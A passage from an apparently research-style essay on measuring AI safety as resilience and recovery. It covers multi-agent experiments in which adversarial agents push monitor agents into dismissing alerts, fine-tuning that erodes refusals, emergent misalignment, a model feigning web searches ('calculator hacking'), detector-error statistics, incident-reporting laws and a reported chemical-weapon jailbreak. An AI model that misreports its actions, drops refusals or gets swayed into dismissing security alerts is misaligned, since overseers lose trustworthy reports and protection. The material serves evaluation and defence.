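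Random testing also becomes worse at finding the weak spot as the number of dimensions grows. If a random disturbance exceeds the threshold by a small amount ε, its chance of escaping is of the order of ε to the power (n − 1)/2 in n dimensions. If ε is 0.01, that is about one in 100 with three dimensions and one in 10²⁰ with 21. A conversation can vary in far more than 21 ways. A model could therefore recover from every random disturbance in a test of any practical size and still have a weakness that an attacker could exploit every time.

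To look for that weakness, an evaluator could measure disturbances by the number of unsafe turns inserted, or by the number of hostile agents in a group, and use an adaptive search to find the smallest one that causes a lasting shift. The algorithm that Klinshov and colleagues use moves along the edge of the basin and needs that edge to be smooth, but there is little reason to expect a smooth edge with text. Other searches would work, but each gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest disturbance. If the best attack found needs three inserted turns, another may need only one.

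### Capture and return in a group of agents

Both measures assume that the system has more than one lasting state. If it has only one, it eventually returns to it after any disturbance, so its basin stability is 1 and there is no threshold to find. This would not make the system safe, because the return could be slow or the state itself could be bad.

The most direct test is to start some runs in a safe state and others in an unsafe one, under identical conditions, and see whether the two sets converge. If they stay apart for much longer than recovery normally takes, there are probably two lasting states. The test requires the disturbance to be over, but in a chat the hostile text usually stays in the model's context. Groups of agents are easier to test because the researcher can remove the hostile agents.

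Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, did this with 12 agents running Llama-3.1-8B. The agents acted as security monitors who either escalated an alert for human review or dismissed it. They met in random pairs, with 12 meetings per round, and chose before seeing their partner's choice. Their instructions rewarded them for matching their partner. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. After 15 undisturbed rounds, the researchers replaced six agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert. The alert in the recovery tests was deliberately borderline, so dismissing it wasn't clearly wrong.

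Magistrali and Shani count a group as captured when, at the end of three rounds in a row, at least 75 per cent of the honest agents' latest choices are dismissals. With six honest agents, that means at least five dismissals. After capture, they tried three remedies in four runs each, following the same six honest agents throughout.

| Remedy | Rounds observed afterwards | Runs that left capture | Runs that later re-entered capture | Runs that ended near their own starting level |
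|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the adversaries with new honest agents that have no memories | 55 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Make the adversaries honest but give them memories from the captured state | 60 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Remove the adversaries and continue with six agents | 90 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

All 12 runs left capture within nine rounds, but all four removal runs re-entered it between rounds 48 and 56. Magistrali and Shani warn against ranking the remedies, because each had only four runs and observation times were unequal. Longer observation of the removal runs doesn't fully explain the difference, because all four re-entries came before round 60, when observation of the second remedy ended. Group size may also matter, because removal leaves only six agents. In the study's undisturbed groups of 12, 24 and 48, average behaviour fluctuated more in smaller groups.

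Re-entry is weak evidence of a second lasting state, because groups can meet the capture criterion without any attack. In two sets of eight runs with no adversaries, one run in the first set and three in the second met it. If six agents each independently dismissed the alert 54 per cent of the time, about a fifth of 90-round runs would meet the criterion by chance. All four removal runs met it, which suggests that the agents' choices were correlated. But none of the 12 runs ended in capture, so these excursions were temporary.

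### A model with one stable state

Magistrali and Shani explain the return with a model fitted only to undisturbed behaviour. They first measured how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert after remembering zero to five dismissals by its partners. Suppose honest agents currently dismiss at rate m, and k of the N agents are adversaries. The chance that an honest agent's partner dismisses is then

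φ = (k + (N − k − 1)m)/(N − 1)

The model treats the five remembered choices as independent draws with this probability and calculates the honest agents' average response, F(m). An equilibrium is a rate m at which F(m) = m. The predicted equilibrium is 0.537 without adversaries and 0.717 with six, and it returns to 0.537 when they are removed. The rates measured in the corresponding tests were 0.528 without adversaries and 0.688 with six.

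Whether a second equilibrium can exist depends on how steeply F rises. If its slope is always below 1, any two starting rates get closer at each step, so they must end up at the same value. Magistrali and Shani calculate an upper bound on the slope by multiplying the largest effect of one more remembered dismissal, about 18 percentage points, by the five memory slots. The bound is 0.904, so the fitted model has exactly one stable state.

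The margin is small. Resampling the data gave a 95 per cent interval for the bound of 0.783 to 1.021. The largest effect also comes from the case with the least data, in which all five remembered partners had dismissed. A bound slightly above 1 wouldn't prove that a second state exists, because the bound is a worst case. The slope at the equilibria was only 0.31 to 0.47. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the fitted model, and real agents could behave differently.

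Another test varied the length of the attack. The average dismissal rate returned to 52.9 per cent after five rounds of pressure and to 53.1 per cent after 30. A group that was moving into a second state would probably have recovered less fully from the longer attack. In an eight-run repeat of the replacement remedy, however, the average never stayed near its starting level long enough to count as recovered, and only four runs ended close to their own starting levels.

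### Groups that stayed where they were pushed

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found groups that did not return. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In each simulation, an agent sees which opinion every other agent supports and then chooses one. The agents have no memory of earlier choices.

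De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B to argue against the group's preferred view on gender. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents caused only a temporary change. The researchers also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents gradually. On the gender question, the group switched at a different point when the number was rising than when it was falling, which is the hysteresis that ecologists look for in lakes.

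They describe an agent's chance of choosing the first opinion as

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The variable m runs from −1 to 1 and measures the balance of opinion in the group, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias. A second lasting state exists only if β is above 1 and h is below a limit that rises with β, from about 0.05 when β is 1.2 to about 0.27 when β is 2. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for a GPT model. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model disfavours, the formula correctly classified most groups as staying there or returning.

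The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. In both, a second state depends on whether agents influence one another strongly enough to sustain a majority once it has tipped. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw 49 opinions and no evidence, while Magistrali and Shani's saw a detailed alert and five remembered choices. De Marzo and colleagues also found no second state on the gender question for Llama 3.1 8B, the model Magistrali and Shani used. The model and the task may explain why the studies' results differ.

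Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses, may also matter. Magistrali and Shani ran their agents at 0.7, while De Marzo and colleagues used 0.2. Magistrali and Shani's bound rises to 1.191 when recalculated for 0.2, and so no longer rules out a second state. But they ran no groups at 0.2, and De Marzo and colleagues saw little change between 0.1 and 0.5 in the models they checked.

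Stubborn agents do not always win the group over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 per cent of a group stubborn moved its average opinion by at most 0.15 but often prevented consensus. Groups running one Llama model went from always reaching consensus to never reaching it. An evaluator who checked only whether the stubborn agents had captured the group would have missed this failure.

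We therefore can't assume that every group of agents has a second lasting state, or that none does. De Marzo and colleagues' "misaligned" states are opinions that go against a model's usual preference, so it is still an open question whether groups can get stuck in harmful actions in the same way.

### Evidence from single conversations

The evidence is thinner for single conversations. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's predicted words drifted from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. Drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the user's goal lowered it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

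Dongre and colleagues appear to find a single stable level of drift, but their method could hardly have found two. They fitted a straight line to the change in drift at each level of drift, and a sloping straight line crosses zero only once. Random variation also creates an apparent pull towards the average, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one. A better test would start conversations at very different levels of drift and check whether they converge on the same level.

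Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, came closer to this by inserting text into 30-step loops in which GPT-4o mini kept continuing its own output. Kaplanski grouped similar outputs into clusters and checked which cluster each loop finished in. About 40 inserted tokens were enough for half of the loops to finish in a different cluster from an undisturbed copy. But two undisturbed copies also finished in different clusters 35 per cent of the time, so much of the apparent effect was chance.

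Lasting change depended on how much earlier text the loops kept. When they kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36 per cent left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When they kept everything, the share was about 50 per cent at 400 tokens and 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500. The higher shares could reflect a second lasting state or the continuing effect of the inserted text, which these loops retained. The clusters also reflect general similarity between texts, so a loop can change cluster without becoming less safe.

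Other studies describe lasting patterns without establishing a safe state and an unsafe one. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models talking to themselves kept ending up in regions characteristic of each model. This is evidence of stable end states, but mostly one per model. Within single responses, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that false answers were harder to escape than correct ones. Disturbing one step corrupted a correct answer in 87.5 per cent of cases. If unsafe responses behave similarly, the unsafe basin could be the larger one, but factual errors alone are not enough to infer that.

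### What memory might change

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, so past events can influence them for much longer than in these experiments. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (Khalighi, Ross and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of memory in simple mathematical models with two stable states. Across 1,000 randomly generated models, memory slowed recovery and usually increased the disturbance needed to cause a lasting shift. In some cases, however, memory could keep a system lingering near the threshold, where even a small extra disturbance would shift it to the other state.

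In Kaplanski's results, loops that kept more text were easier to move permanently. This suggests that a longer memory may make an AI agent easier to tip, not harder as in the mathematical models. Longer memory also slows the models' return, but whether it does so for agents is still a conjecture. Memory in the models carries the influence of the system's whole past, with recent states counting most, whereas an agent's notes can contain one planted instruction that outweighs everything else.

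The conjecture about slow return seems safer. Magistrali and Shani's agents made about two choices per round, so new memories replaced all five old ones in two or three rounds, and most groups left capture soon afterwards. Agents that remembered 500 meetings might stay captured far longer, even if the group had only one stable state. An evaluator who stopped after 30 rounds could mistake that slow return for permanent capture.

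Khalighi and colleagues also show that counting every threshold crossing is misleading, because a system with memory can hover near the threshold and cross it repeatedly without settling on the other side. They count only committed transitions, in which the system reaches the core of the other basin and stays there. For an AI agent, an evaluator could count a transition only if unsafe behaviour continues for a stated number of turns after the attack ends, well beyond the usual recovery time. The re-entries in the removal runs would probably not qualify.

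In the same models, collapse sometimes came long after the stress had ended. Agents with memory might also collapse late, though nobody appears to have tested this. A check straight after an attack would miss a delayed collapse, so repeating the check days later would be an easy precaution.

### Basins in a model's weights

AI researchers also use "basin" in a different sense, for a region of model weights in which the model stays safe. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and developers or users can change them by fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the "safety basin" by shifting a model's weights in random directions and measuring how safe it remained. Its VISAGE score averages the safety margin over those directions. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the safety basin as the region of nearby weights in which attack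 success stays below a chosen limit.

In ecological terms, the VISAGE score measures how much change a model withstands. It does not measure a basin of return, because changed weights do not move back on their own. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a VISAGE score of 56.1 for its repair method, well above the alternatives, but the score relies on random weight shifts, which may never sample the particular direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses "attraction basin" in a different sense, for clusters of prompts that make a model fail.

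Researchers can measure how much work it takes to restore a model after fine-tuning has weakened its safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 harmless training examples and reduced attack success to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Just starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced attack success substantially, which suggests that the training had suppressed the model's ability to refuse without erasing it.

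*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar result for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as faulty code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Light fine-tuning easily mitigated the misalignment, but the researchers limit that conclusion to this type of misalignment.

Repair was less complete in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which compared several ways of misaligning models and realigning them. Realignment only partly undid the damage and often made the models slightly less useful. A method called DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, generally restored the most safety but reduced usefulness. Some realignment methods made models with already robust safeguards less safe. Together with the earlier finding that damage from retraining by imitation is harder to repair than damage from retraining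 by reinforcement learning, this suggests that the difficulty of repair depends heavily on how the damage happened.

A model that is easy to repair may also be easy to damage again. If ten examples can restore its refusals, the refusals may depend on a shallow mechanism that a few other examples could disable. An evaluator should therefore repeat the harmful training after the repair and check whether the model has become any harder to damage.

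None of these results measures basin size, because someone deliberately repaired the model each time. Weights could show a true basin of return only if training continued for reasons other than repair. To test this, a developer could damage a copy of a model, resume its ordinary training with no added safety examples, and see whether safety came back. Ordinary training might not restore it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also describes an internal version of GPT-4o that gave unprompted suicide recommendations, and training it on harmless human-written data made the problem worse.

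### Slowing recovery as a warning

If a system has a threshold, it would be useful to know when the system is getting close to it. In many mathematical models, recovery from small disturbances slows as a tipping point approaches, because the forces pulling the system back weaken. One sign of this "critical slowing down" is rising autocorrelation, meaning that each measurement becomes more similar to the one before.

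*Human Values Matter* (2026) applied this idea to simulated communities of language-model agents with different values. One community had an autocorrelation of 0.985 from one step to the next, compared with 0.958 for a community without one of the values. If deviations shrank by a constant factor each step, they would take about 46 steps to halve in the first community and 16 in the second. However, a steady trend in the data would also produce high autocorrelation, and slow recovery alone doesn't establish that a tipping point is near.

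Magistrali and Shani tested whether such signals could predict capture, using 84 runs, of which 18 ended in capture. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, variance and autocorrelation each scored 0.58, and a combination of the two scored 0.60. With false alarms limited to 10 per cent of the control windows, the variance signal gave advance warning of only one of the 18 captures. One would expect this if the group has a single stable state and captures are partly chance fluctuations, because there would be no tipping point to approach.

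The evidence from ecology is also mixed. Khalighi and colleagues cite studies of lakes and microbes in which the signals rose but no collapse followed, or stayed weak before a collapse. In their own models, memory slows recovery even far from a threshold, so an agent that has only accumulated more notes could trigger a false alarm.

A threshold can also move closer without slowing recovery from small disturbances. Suppose forest cover C changes at a rate of C(1 − C) − 0.2C when it is above some critical level, and at −0.2C below it. The forest settles at 80 per cent cover, and small disturbances there shrink at a rate of 0.8. If a drier climate raises the critical level from 20 to 70 per cent cover, the forest can recover from only 30 per cent of possible starting levels, down from 80 per cent. The rate at which small disturbances shrink stays at 0.8, because it depends only on conditions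 near 80 per cent cover.

Warnings may also come too late. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) studied slow systems that tip and then drive faster ones. Signals from the faster system typically gave warning only once the slow one had started to tip. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) recommends assessing separately how a system recovers, how it escapes and how the change spreads through space, and treating slowing as only one part of that assessment.

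For a deployed AI system, the easiest version would be to apply the same small disturbance every week and record how many turns the model takes to recover. If recovery takes longer over time, that would be a good reason to investigate whether or not a threshold exists, because slower recovery is itself harmful. A steady recovery time would be little reassurance, because developers change models in sudden updates, and a system that crosses a threshold in a single update would give no gradual warning.

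## Which deployment data could estimate each quantity

Researchers have estimated p, q and basin size almost entirely from tests. An operator also has records of real use: conversation logs, logs of its agents' actions, and files on suspended accounts. Vulnerability reports from outsiders and reports on past incidents provide dates. Planted test cases are attacks or failures that the operator inserts into its own service, so it knows the right answer in advance.

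The table matches each quantity to the data that could estimate it. The estimators are standard, but applying them to deployed AI systems in this way is a proposal.

| Quantity | Data source | Unit of observation | Estimator | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Conversation and agent logs, planted attacks | One attack attempt | 1 − failures/attempts, for each type of attack | Logs don't mark attempts as attacks, and undetected failures are missing |
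| Return rate | Conversation and agent logs with every step labelled | One turn or action that follows an unsafe one | Share that are safe (q), during and after the attack | Bans, cut-offs and departing users end episodes early |
| Completeness of recovery | The same fixed requests before and after an incident, sampled logs | One service in one week | Settled unsafe rate minus the reference rate | A new model version or a change in users can look like recovery |
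| Time to containment | Account enforcement records, incident reports | One account or incident | Median from a survival curve | Accounts that nobody caught are missing |
| Repair time | Vulnerability and incident reports | One weakness | Median from a survival curve, with unrepaired weaknesses censored | Undisclosed weaknesses are missing |
| Basin size | Planted conversations or agent states that have already failed | One disturbed state | Share that return without help in a stated time | Planted states may not resemble real ones |

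Estimates of basin size depend most on planted cases because, in ordinary logs, attackers choose which disturbed states occur. The operator also often steps in before anyone can see whether the system would have recovered on its own.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published figures from live traffic. It analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using an AI grader to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the grader found prohibited harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses, hate in 39.0 and prohibited self-harm content in 3.7.

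The grader labelled only the last response in each sample, so these rates combine how often the model fails with how long each failure lasts. OpenAI could start to separate the two with little extra grading. The GPT-5.4 sample contained about 700,000 responses, so roughly 440 of them would be harassment. Grading the next response in each of those conversations would give a first estimate of q. The sample would contain only about 26 self-harm cases, too few for a useful estimate.

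Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* gives 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half. The doubling in bans could reflect more misuse, better detection or more users. Some bans are also unrelated to unsafe responses, since Anthropic can close accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region.

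The share of bans that were overturned, about 0.1 per cent, is not a reliable error rate because about 95 per cent of banned users never appealed. The time from an account's first violation to its ban would be more useful for measuring recovery, but the published totals don't include it.

No developer appears to have published the return rate per turn, completeness of recovery or basin size for a live service. Repair times exist for a few individual incidents, such as the GPT-4o rollback, but nobody seems to publish them for all the weaknesses a company has handled. Bengio and colleagues find a similar gap in data on harm. AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

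### The missing denominator

Resistance is measured per attack attempt, while OpenAI's rates are per response. Users don't label their messages as attacks, so the number of attempts is unknown. If a service gives 40 unsafe responses per 100,000 requests and 200 of those requests were attacks, one attack in five worked. If 4,000 were attacks, one in a hundred did. The overall rate would also double if twice as many people attacked an unchanged model.

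An operator could estimate the number of attacks by labelling a random sample of user messages. The labellers should not see the responses, because a harmful response makes the request look hostile. The sample would also need to be large, because at 200 attacks per 100,000 messages, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 attacks.

Some attacks will still look like ordinary requests. If both the labeller and the detector that checks responses miss a disguised attack, it is counted as neither an attempt nor a failure. Such attacks are probably among the most successful, so leaving them out makes the service look more resistant than it is.

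### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

When failures are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 1.2 per cent of all responses. If the true unsafe rate is t, the detector should flag 0.90t + 0.01(1 − t). Setting this equal to 0.012 and solving for t gives

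t = (0.012 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0022

The true rate is therefore about 0.22 per cent, less than a fifth of the apparent rate. In 10,000 responses, the detector would flag about 20 of the 22 unsafe ones and 100 safe ones. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, corrects its results with this "adjusted count" method.

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate is 0.9 per cent instead of 1, the estimate rises to 0.34 per cent. At 1.1 per cent, it falls to 0.11 per cent, and above 1.2 per cent it becomes negative. If the evaluator had found ten false alarms in 1,000 safe responses, the 95 per cent interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The true unsafe rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.8 per cent. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would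 take about 38,000 safe responses. *AuAu* allows for this uncertainty by resampling the human-labelled data along with the test results.

OpenAI's grader must be far more accurate than the one in this example, since a 1 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 flags per 100,000 responses. But with only 3.7 self-harm flags per 100,000 responses, two false alarms per 100,000 would make more than half of those flags wrong. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. The easiest check is for people to review the flagged responses, since there are so few. That removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures the grader missed.

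The adjusted count also corrects only the overall share, so it can't remove false recoveries.

### Failures that no detector found

A second detector can help estimate how many failures the first one missed. Suppose detector A finds 80 unsafe conversations in a set of logs and detector B finds 60, with 40 found by both. B found half of A's 80. If the detectors work independently, B should also have found half of all the unsafe conversations, so the total is 60/0.5, or 120. Together the detectors found 100 different conversations, which leaves about 20 that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

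The weak point is the assumption that the detectors are independent. If the logs contained another 80 unsafe conversations in a coded language that both detectors miss, A, B and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 120, but the true total would be 200. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to catch the same obvious cases and miss the same disguised ones, which makes the estimate too low.

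Detectors that specialise in different cases cause the opposite error. If A reads mainly English and B mainly Spanish, they might share only 10 cases instead of 40, and the estimate would rise to 480. False alarms also distort the estimate. If 20 of A's cases and 20 of B's were false alarms, and none were shared, the corrected estimate would be 60 × 40/40, or 60. An evaluator should have people confirm the flagged cases before doing the calculation.

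A classifier and a stream of user complaints are probably a better pair than two classifiers, because they detect failures in different ways. But neither will detect a disguised request that succeeds if the user doesn't report it. Having people read a random sample in full avoids much of this problem, but the sample needs to be very large when failures are rare.

### Planted cases

An operator can also measure what its detectors miss by planting conversations that contain failures. If a monitor finds 70 of 100 planted conversations, its sensitivity to that kind of failure is about 70 per cent. The operator has to mark the planted conversations in its own records so that they don't inflate the unsafe rate. The planted conversations also need enough variety, since a monitor that has learned to recognise last month's cases may do worse on real ones.

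Planted attacks supply the total number of attacks needed to calculate a resistance rate, which is otherwise missing, because the operator knows how many it sent. Sending each request only once will usually miss rare failures. A request that fails once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. This rate can still matter because a million such requests would produce about 1,000 unsafe responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that repeated sampling drew harmful responses from apparently safe models on many more requests.

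The paper's solution is importance sampling. The evaluator draws responses from a less safe "proposal" model and weights each harmful one by how likely the tested model is to produce it, relative to the proposal model. A response that is 1,000 times as likely from the proposal model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The evaluator must know each response's probability under both models, so the method suits a developer better than an outsider. It also works poorly if the two models fail in different ways.

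To estimate basin size for agents, an operator has to restart them from states in which they have already misbehaved, and it can't safely do this on real systems. Williams and colleagues worked on the same problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model simulated the results of the agent's actions, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier results and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when it had all of them.

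That result is encouraging, but small differences between a simulation and the real service can still cause large errors. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. A basin size estimated from simulated agents could be wrong for the same reason.

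### Conversations that end for a reason

Survival methods such as Kaplan–Meier assume that cases that drop out would have continued much like those that remain, which is often false in deployment. Operators ban the most dangerous accounts, classifiers cut off the most harmful conversations, and attackers leave once they have what they want. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because a case's early end is evidence of how it would have turned out.

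In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations that have just gone wrong, half are mild failures, from which the model has a 50 per cent chance of recovering at the next turn, and half are severe, with a 10 per cent chance. If no conversations are ended early, 30 recover on average. If a classifier ends 40 of the severe conversations before the model can recover, an average of 26 of the remaining 60 recover. The measured recovery rate therefore rises from 30 to 43 per cent, even though the model is no better at recovering.

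Resistance estimates have the same problem, and the bias can go in either direction. If the operator bans people with the strongest attacks, later attempts come from weaker attackers and the model appears more resistant. If attackers who are making no progress give up, those who continue are more likely to succeed and the model appears less resistant.

Recording why each conversation ended lets evaluators calculate lower and upper limits on the recovery rate. In the example, the rate would be 26 per cent if none of the 40 missing conversations would have recovered, and 66 per cent if all of them would have. The true rate of 30 per cent lies within that range, which is too wide to be much use.

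The operator could narrow it by continuing copies of the missing conversations in a test. If the classifier stopped the model before it answered, the model can answer the user's last recorded message without the classifier. Williams and colleagues use recorded messages similarly to forecast how a new model will behave. After a ban, or after a satisfied attacker has left, there is no next message, so the evaluator has to write one, such as a plain prohibited request. The test then can't show what that user would have done.

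### Repeat users and changing versions

One user can produce many episodes, which tend to resemble one another. Suppose 1,000 failed conversations came from 20 accounts, with 50 each. If the outcomes within an account have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 conversations contain about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or 93, independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the margin of error less than a third of the correct size. Analysts usually correct for this by resampling whole accounts to calculate the margin, though one person may have several accounts.

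Users also learn between conversations. Someone who broke the model on Monday may start Tuesday's conversation with the wording that worked, so the second attack is stronger than the first. If the model fails faster on Tuesday, that doesn't mean Monday's attack weakened it. Comparing only first episodes across users would avoid this problem but would discard the data from later episodes.

The service also changes. In OpenAI's data, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model release than between releases, although the categories that changed most varied more between releases. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each release, so a model's name does not identify a fixed system.

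Accounting for changes to the system matters most when estimating recovery after an incident. If the unsafe rate jumps on Monday and returns to normal by Friday, but the operator changed the system prompt on Wednesday, the operator can't use that data to separate natural recovery from the effect of the new prompt. Operators should start a new data series after each change. If they also keep a copy of the old version, they can send both versions the same fixed set of requests, which would show how much of the improvement came from the change.

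### What privacy limits remove

OpenAI's ChatGPT figures cover only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic. People planning misuse have an obvious reason to choose settings that keep their conversations out of such samples, so the measured rates may be too low for the service as a whole.

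OpenAI also removed identifiers linked to accounts before the analysis. This protects users, but without some other link between conversations, researchers can't group episodes by the same person. An operator could instead replace each account identifier with a random code used for only one study. Some risk would remain, because several conversations by one person can reveal who they are even without a name.

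Publishing the results requires much less information. For each type of harm, an operator could release counts of four pairs of consecutive responses: safe then safe, safe then unsafe, unsafe then safe, and unsafe then unsafe. Those counts are enough to calculate p and q, and they include no conversation text. Separate counts for turns during and after attacks would be better still. The operator could combine very small counts over a longer period.

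Outside researchers can already practise on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer the final message in 100,000 of these conversations. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Labelling every response in WildChat would give transition counts for the old models, but not for a new one, because users wrote their later messages in reply to the old models. The users had also agreed to the release of their chats, which may have discouraged some attackers.

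### What the law would supply

New reporting laws will give governments some of the missing dates, but none of the rules below requires separate dates for containment and repair.

| Rule | Status | Dates a report must include |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | One date for the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | One date for the incident |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the legal duty to report is in force | Start and end dates |
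| EU draft form for high-risk AI systems | Draft, with the main high-risk duties postponed | Start and end dates, detection, and when the company realised it had to report |

California gives developers of the largest models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's form must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. "The date" could mean when the incident began or when it was discovered. Developers may amend their reports later but don't have to, so the state might never learn when the problem was fixed.

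Few of the failures an evaluator would want to study count as critical safety incidents. The term covers death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third type is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Even a widely used jailbreak doesn't qualify if it causes no such harm.

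New York's law has the same four fields, but New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states also define catastrophic risk identically. A shorter deadline helps officials respond, but it makes the first report less useful for measuring recovery. Many repairs take longer than three days, and only a compulsory follow-up report would supply their dates.

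California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Outside researchers would see these totals, which probably won't contain enough detail to estimate a recovery time. Members of the public can report incidents too, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential portal for this.

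The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closest to what an evaluator needs. The law requires providers of these models to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, explains how. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the Commission's template for these reports to 4 November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* predicted that the template would have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. It also notes that following the Code is voluntary, although the Commission accepts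 it as a way to show compliance.

The Code calls for an end date but doesn't specify what has to end. For the bank's fraudulent emails, the date could be Monday morning (when the first user stopped), Wednesday (when the operator suspended the accounts), or the following Monday (when the new model came out). An incident counts as "resolved" once the company has taken corrective measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. This definition doesn't settle the date either, because it combines repair with undoing the harm and doesn't require a test of whether the repair worked.

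Unlike the American laws, the Code also calls for patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. If companies counted these consistently, regulators would have part of the denominator for resistance.

The EU has a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions. The draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the software version and the number of users affected, which are both useful for measuring exposure. It also covers what the company did to fix the problem, but not when. When the European Commission published the draft in September 2025, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI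 incidents*, 2025).

The EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists the postponed sections, which don't include the reporting duty. They do include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until then. Reporting for general-purpose models was not delayed, according to the National Law Review. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the EU's AI Office will supervise systems built by the same company as the underlying model and receive serious-incident reports. The Office could therefore compare a model's failures with those of the service built on it.

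### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders often find weaknesses before the developer does, and the date of their report is a good starting point for measuring repair time. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that many reports never reach anyone who will act on them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

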